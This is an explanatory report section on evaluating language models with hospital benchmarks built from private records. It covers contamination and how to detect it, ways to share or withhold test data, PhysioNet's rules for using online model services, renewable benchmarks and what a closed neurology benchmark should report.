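A hospital that has to choose between two models has a strong reason to test them on its own records, which have the right patients, language and templates. Many faults in the benchmark affect both models alike, so they distort the comparison less than they distort either score. Results from Taiwan and Columbia also suggest that a score from elsewhere could be off by more than the gap between competing models.

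But a model also scores higher on a local benchmark when it makes the same mistakes as the department. Repeating the test every year won't reveal those mistakes, so the hospital still needs some follow-up data or outside reviews.

A hospital's local tests are often too small to detect gradual change. With 100 new records each quarter and an accuracy near 80%, a drop of less than about 11 points between two quarters could easily be due to chance. If the hospital suspects that a software update has made the model worse, it can run both versions on the same old records for a more precise answer. It needs new records to find out whether its patients or its note-keeping have changed.

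Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run models on both a public benchmark and their own records, then publish only how well the public results predicted the local ones. No records would leave the hospital, and developers would learn which public benchmarks predict local performance. Each hospital would still need reliable diagnoses for its records, so it would still have to do the work of building a local benchmark. For a hospital choosing a model, the score on 300 carefully checked local records is probably a better guide than a high place in a national ranking, but that score applies to that hospital and not to neurology in general.

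## Sharing a benchmark built from private records

A hospital can use its own benchmark to choose a model without sharing the records. If it publishes the scores, though, outsiders will want to check them. If they had the records, they could find wrong reference diagnoses, repeat the test and try other models. But developers may also train models on public records, and those models' later scores may partly reflect memorization. Keeping the records private prevents this, but then readers can't check the scores themselves.

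XMEMRs was still private when its developers published scores on it, and they later announced a release of the data. The models they tested are too old to have been trained on that release, but newer ones might have been.

### How contamination raises a score

The effect of contamination, meaning test cases or their answers in a model's training data, depends on how many of the cases the model has seen and how much better it does on them:

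observed accuracy = (1 − c) × a + c × m

Here c is the share of contaminated records, a is the model's accuracy on uncontaminated records, and m is its accuracy on contaminated ones. If c is 20%, a is 60% and m is 95%, the model scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. A second model with 64% accuracy and no contaminated records would rank lower, although it is more accurate on uncontaminated records.

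Having seen a record doesn't always help a model. If the training data contained a patient's scan report but not the diagnosis, m may be barely higher than a.

### Looking for traces of a test in a model

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. One way is to show the model the start of a record and see whether it can continue word for word. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) did this with 200 radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, cutting each report in the middle of its findings and comparing the model's continuation with the real ending. The paper also compared each continuation with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists use many stock phrases that a model could reproduce without having seen the original.

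| Model | Average longest match with the real ending, in tokens | Average longest match with a random report | Exact ten-token matches with the real ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B (open) | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% |

No model produced a ten-token match with a random report. The two commercial models therefore show weak signs of exposure to the real reports, but the longest match was only 12 tokens and their samples were small. Li and colleagues conclude that they can neither establish memorisation nor rule out earlier exposure.

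They doubt that contamination explains their benchmark's ranking, because Nemotron, which showed no trace of it, was not the weakest model. This argument is weak, because the ranking uses F1, which penalised Claude for listing 5.78 diagnoses per patient when the reference averaged 1.43. On recall, the two models with traces of contamination, Claude (0.83) and GPT-5.5 (0.76), scored higher than Nemotron (0.65). Their better argument is that models without special training found only 3–31% of the diagnoses that the input didn't state outright, whereas a model that had memorised the patients' files should have supplied many of them.

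*MedFact* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark of Chinese medical texts, used a similar test. Its developers gave models the first half of each text and found negligible overlap between the models' continuations and the actual second half. They took this as strong evidence that the models had never seen the benchmark, but a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

The same test would work on the website records in NEEMRs. If Qwen2.5 could continue those records but not the hospital records in XMEMRs, contamination might explain part of its higher score on NEEMRs.

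*From Small to Large* describes a test for memorised exam questions, in which models saw only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of 2,576 questions. Some options are distinctive enough to give the question away, so a correct reconstruction doesn't prove memorisation. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and this gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. Some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which would explain some of the gap. Most of the models' correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so memory probably accounts for only a minor part of their scores.

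### Comparing old cases with new ones

A model can't have trained on a case that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on case reports published in different periods. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of the cases from before its cutoff, and its score was nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases from after it.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from English and Chinese online medical communities for *LiveMedBench*, so their results are the closest evidence on website records such as CMEMR. Of the 38 models they tested, 84% scored lower on cases from after the model's training cutoff than on earlier ones. They interpret this as a sign of widespread contamination.

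Both teams acknowledge that outdated medical knowledge could also cause such a drop. It probably caused much of the drop in LiveMedBench, since the models recovered a large part of the loss when they could look up medical information. A neurology benchmark could help separate the two causes. The criteria for diagnosing migraine change little from year to year, so a sudden drop on migraine cases at a model's cutoff would point to contamination rather than outdated knowledge.

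Such comparisons are more convincing with several models whose cutoffs differ. If all the models do worse on cases from the same month, those cases are probably harder, whereas a drop at each model's own cutoff is more likely due to the training data. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes an analysis that splits cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* at each model's cutoff and uses 20 answers per case to reduce random variation.

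Some developers exclude old cases that models may have seen in training. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) excluded case reports published before July 2024, to match the cutoffs of two of the models it tested. This protection lasts only until developers train the next models. For hospital records, the relevant date is when they were first released, so a 2015 record that never left the hospital is safer than a case report published last year.

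Developers can also prepare for contamination before releasing a benchmark. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes DyePack, a method that mixes specially made samples into a test set and flags models that respond to them. In a simplified version, a hospital could add ten invented records with four answer options each and pick each "correct" option at random. A model that had never seen the file would match two or three by luck. Its chance of matching eight or more is about 1 in 2,400, so a model that did would almost certainly have trained on the file. The hospital would have to leave these records out of the score and keep secret which ones they are.

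### Arrangements between open and closed

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Everything in the released files | Contamination and re-identification |
| Controlled access | Approved users | The same, once approved | Depends on users obeying the rules |
| Models run inside the hospital | Hospital staff | Only what the hospital publishes | Some of the best models may be unavailable |
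| Server that accepts models and returns scores | Hospital staff | The scores of their own models | Repeated attempts can inflate scores |
| Hidden test set with public examples | Anyone for the examples, hospital staff for the rest | The format, the scoring and the examples | The examples may be better than the hidden records |

Controlled access is the usual choice for clinical notes. MIMIC's users must be trained and approved, and PhysioNet's licence forbids them to share their access and limits them to scientific research. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anyone who shares a dataset or model derived from MIMIC should do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. These restrictions reduce contamination but don't rule it out. Li and colleagues write that text derived from MIMIC circulates widely.

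Running models inside the hospital keeps the text under the hospital's control. Small open models fit on hardware that many hospitals already own, but they are usually weaker. In *From Small to Large*, the larger model from each company scored 10.1 points higher than the smaller one on exam questions with answer options and 13.4 points higher without them. Testing only small models would therefore underestimate what current AI can do with the records. Some hospitals avoid this limit by using commercial models in secure installations, with contracts that protect patient data.

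A server lets outside developers test their models without seeing the records. It has to accept the model itself, because a developer who submits only answers must have read the records. MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, uses a simpler version that makes the questions public and hides only the test answers. This protects the answers but adds work for users. *From Small to Large* used 1,000 questions from another part of MedMCQA, where the answers are public.

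Repeated submissions also let developers benefit from luck. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a server that tests them on 200 records. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. Versions of one model make many of the same errors, so luck would raise the best score by less than this in practice. A hospital should still limit attempts and publish how many each team made.

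Public examples show outsiders what the hidden records look like and which answers the scorer accepts. They can be invented or come from patients who agreed to publication. If the hospital picks the examples at random, rather than choosing unusually clear cases, it can also compare a model's scores on the public and hidden records. A model that does much better on the public records has probably trained on them.

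### PhysioNet's rules for commercial models

Even a closed benchmark can leak during testing, because a hospital that runs it on a company's online model sends every record to that company. PhysioNet has had to deal with this problem since ChatGPT became popular.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) said that the data use agreement prohibits sending records to ChatGPT or through the APIs of companies like OpenAI. For researchers who wanted to use GPT models, it suggested specific services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, provided the researchers opted out of human review.

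The current notice is PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), dated 24 September. It repeats the ban on sharing data with third parties, "strongly" recommends running models locally and no longer endorses any service. Researchers who use a cloud service anyway must make sure that it:

- keeps none of the data
- doesn't train models on it
- doesn't let employees review it.

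If they can't fully verify how the service handles data, they should not use it. PhysioNet warns that even a service that promises "zero data retention" may keep text in logs or temporary storage.

The notice is hard to apply because it says the agreement bans online platforms, then lists conditions for using them. Read cautiously, it allows a cloud service only if the provider can't access or keep the text. Researchers remain responsible for compliance. A hospital that writes its own agreement could avoid the ambiguity by naming the services and settings it allows.

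### Renewing a benchmark from new patients

Another way to deal with contamination is to replace the test regularly. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Stanford to do this. The benchmark, BRIE, tests whether a model can use a patient's older notes to answer questions a doctor might have when admitting the patient, such as how an earlier infection was treated.

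Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from 63,878 de-identified notes on 68 patients and removed duplicates. It then read these facts alongside the admission note and wrote the benchmark's questions and answers. The admission note showed what mattered to the doctors, but every answer had to be based on the older notes.

Fifteen physicians checked the resulting 675 questions, with two physicians reviewing each question. They judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 89.8% of the answers complete. Filtering left 508 questions in the final set. The filter was fairly lenient, since an answer could stay even if only one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant.

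Claude Opus 4.7 performed best, but its answers left out about 22% of the facts in the reference answers. Some of these omissions were reasonable. Physicians reviewed a sample of 100 questions and found that 87 had at least one other valid interpretation. When Cahoon and colleagues scored each answer against the interpretation that suited it best, the average share of facts found rose by 12 points.

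Running the generator on the records of 100 patients admitted in 2026 renewed the benchmark with 1,000 new questions, without any work by clinicians. The one model tested on both sets, Qwen 3.5 27B, found 73% of the facts in the original benchmark and 70% in the new one, so the new questions were about as difficult.

Similar difficulty doesn't prove similar quality, because faulty questions also lower scores. Physicians checked the original 675 questions and removed a quarter of them. If the new questions are faulty at the same rate, about 250 of the 1,000 would fail the same checks. A hospital could estimate the actual rate by having clinicians review a random sample of each new version.

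Renewing the benchmark also makes it harder to compare results over time. If a model scores 75% on this year's questions and an older model scored 70% on last year's, the hospital has to run the older model on this year's questions before it can call the newer model better.

Cahoon and colleagues have published their code and plan to release the records, with surrogates in place of real identifiers, through Stanford's data portal, Redivis. Users will have to sign a data use agreement and complete ethics training. Other hospitals could run the generator on their own notes, but it may not work as well there, and Cahoon and colleagues say this still needs testing.

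Renewing a benchmark costs much more when clinicians check every case. LiveClin draws on new case reports twice a year, and physicians spent 1,772 hours reviewing its questions, at a cost of about $42,000. A neurology department may also see too few patients with a rare disease to replace its test cases every year.

### What a benchmark card can disclose

A benchmark card is a structured description that developers publish with a test set. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) includes a detailed card for its benchmark, which tests whether models can request the right brain and spine scans, one at a time, and reach a diagnosis. The cases come from EuroRad, a public collection of teaching cases, but developers using private records could fill in most of the same fields without releasing the records.

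The card reports that physicians annotated 211 cases, of which 191 were kept. It describes the annotators' roles, the scoring rules and the known risks, including the chance that models have already seen the published cases. It also rules out uses such as patient care. Of the 191 cases, 174 are rare or extremely rare, so readers can tell that the scores don't apply to an ordinary ward.

The paper's appendix also reports that physicians agreed 75.2% of the time on how important each scan was, with a kappa of 0.36. Senior physicians had to settle disagreements in 182 of the 211 cases. A language model had drafted the case files, and physicians corrected errors in 137 of them. Reporting these figures makes the benchmark look less tidy, but it lets readers see how much the reference answers depend on judgement.

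Documentation can also be wrong. The paper's main text states that the 20 dropped cases are still in the released dataset, but the card describes a release of 191 cases. Readers can settle the contradiction by downloading DDx-TRACE and counting the cases. They could not do this with a closed benchmark, so a card for private records needs outside confirmation. For example, a neurologist from another hospital could sign a confidentiality agreement, check 100 random records against the card and publish the number of errors.

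### What a closed specialty benchmark should report

Two reporting guidelines cover much of what readers need: STARD, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in health care. Neither is designed specifically for test sets that outsiders can't open, so the list below adds items from the DDx-TRACE card and other items that address the problems of closed data. The examples describe an invented neurology benchmark.

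| What to report | Example | Guideline or model |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | Adults admitted to one neurology ward from January 2024 to June 2025 | STARD, TRIPOD-LLM |
| Exclusions | 1,400 eligible records, 400 excluded, with a count for each reason | STARD |
| Case mix | Age, sex and number of patients per disease, with diseases that affect fewer than five patients grouped together to protect privacy | STARD |
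| Input text | Sections included, average length, wording removed to prevent answer leakage, and one invented record in full | – |
| De-identification | Method, share of identifiers found in a hand-checked sample, and a model's score before and after | – |
| Reference diagnoses | Two neurologists worked independently, a third settled disagreements, none saw the models' answers, and 300 records had follow-up | STARD |
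| Agreement | Kappa for each common disease before discussion, with the full counts | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Remaining errors | An outside neurologist found 3 faulty records in a random sample of 100 | – |
| Scoring | Public code, label density, rule for matching names and number of diagnoses allowed | *DDx-TRACE* |
| Models | Exact versions, test dates, instructions and settings | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Comparisons | Scores of neurologists on the same text and of a program that always gives the commonest diagnoses | – |
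| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling patients, overall and for each common disease | STARD |
| Exposure | Everyone who has had the records, every online service that received them, and the result of a continuation test | – |
| Version | A change log and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file | *DDx-TRACE* |
| Use and access | Intended and excluded uses, how to submit a model and how to report a suspected error | *DDx-TRACE* |
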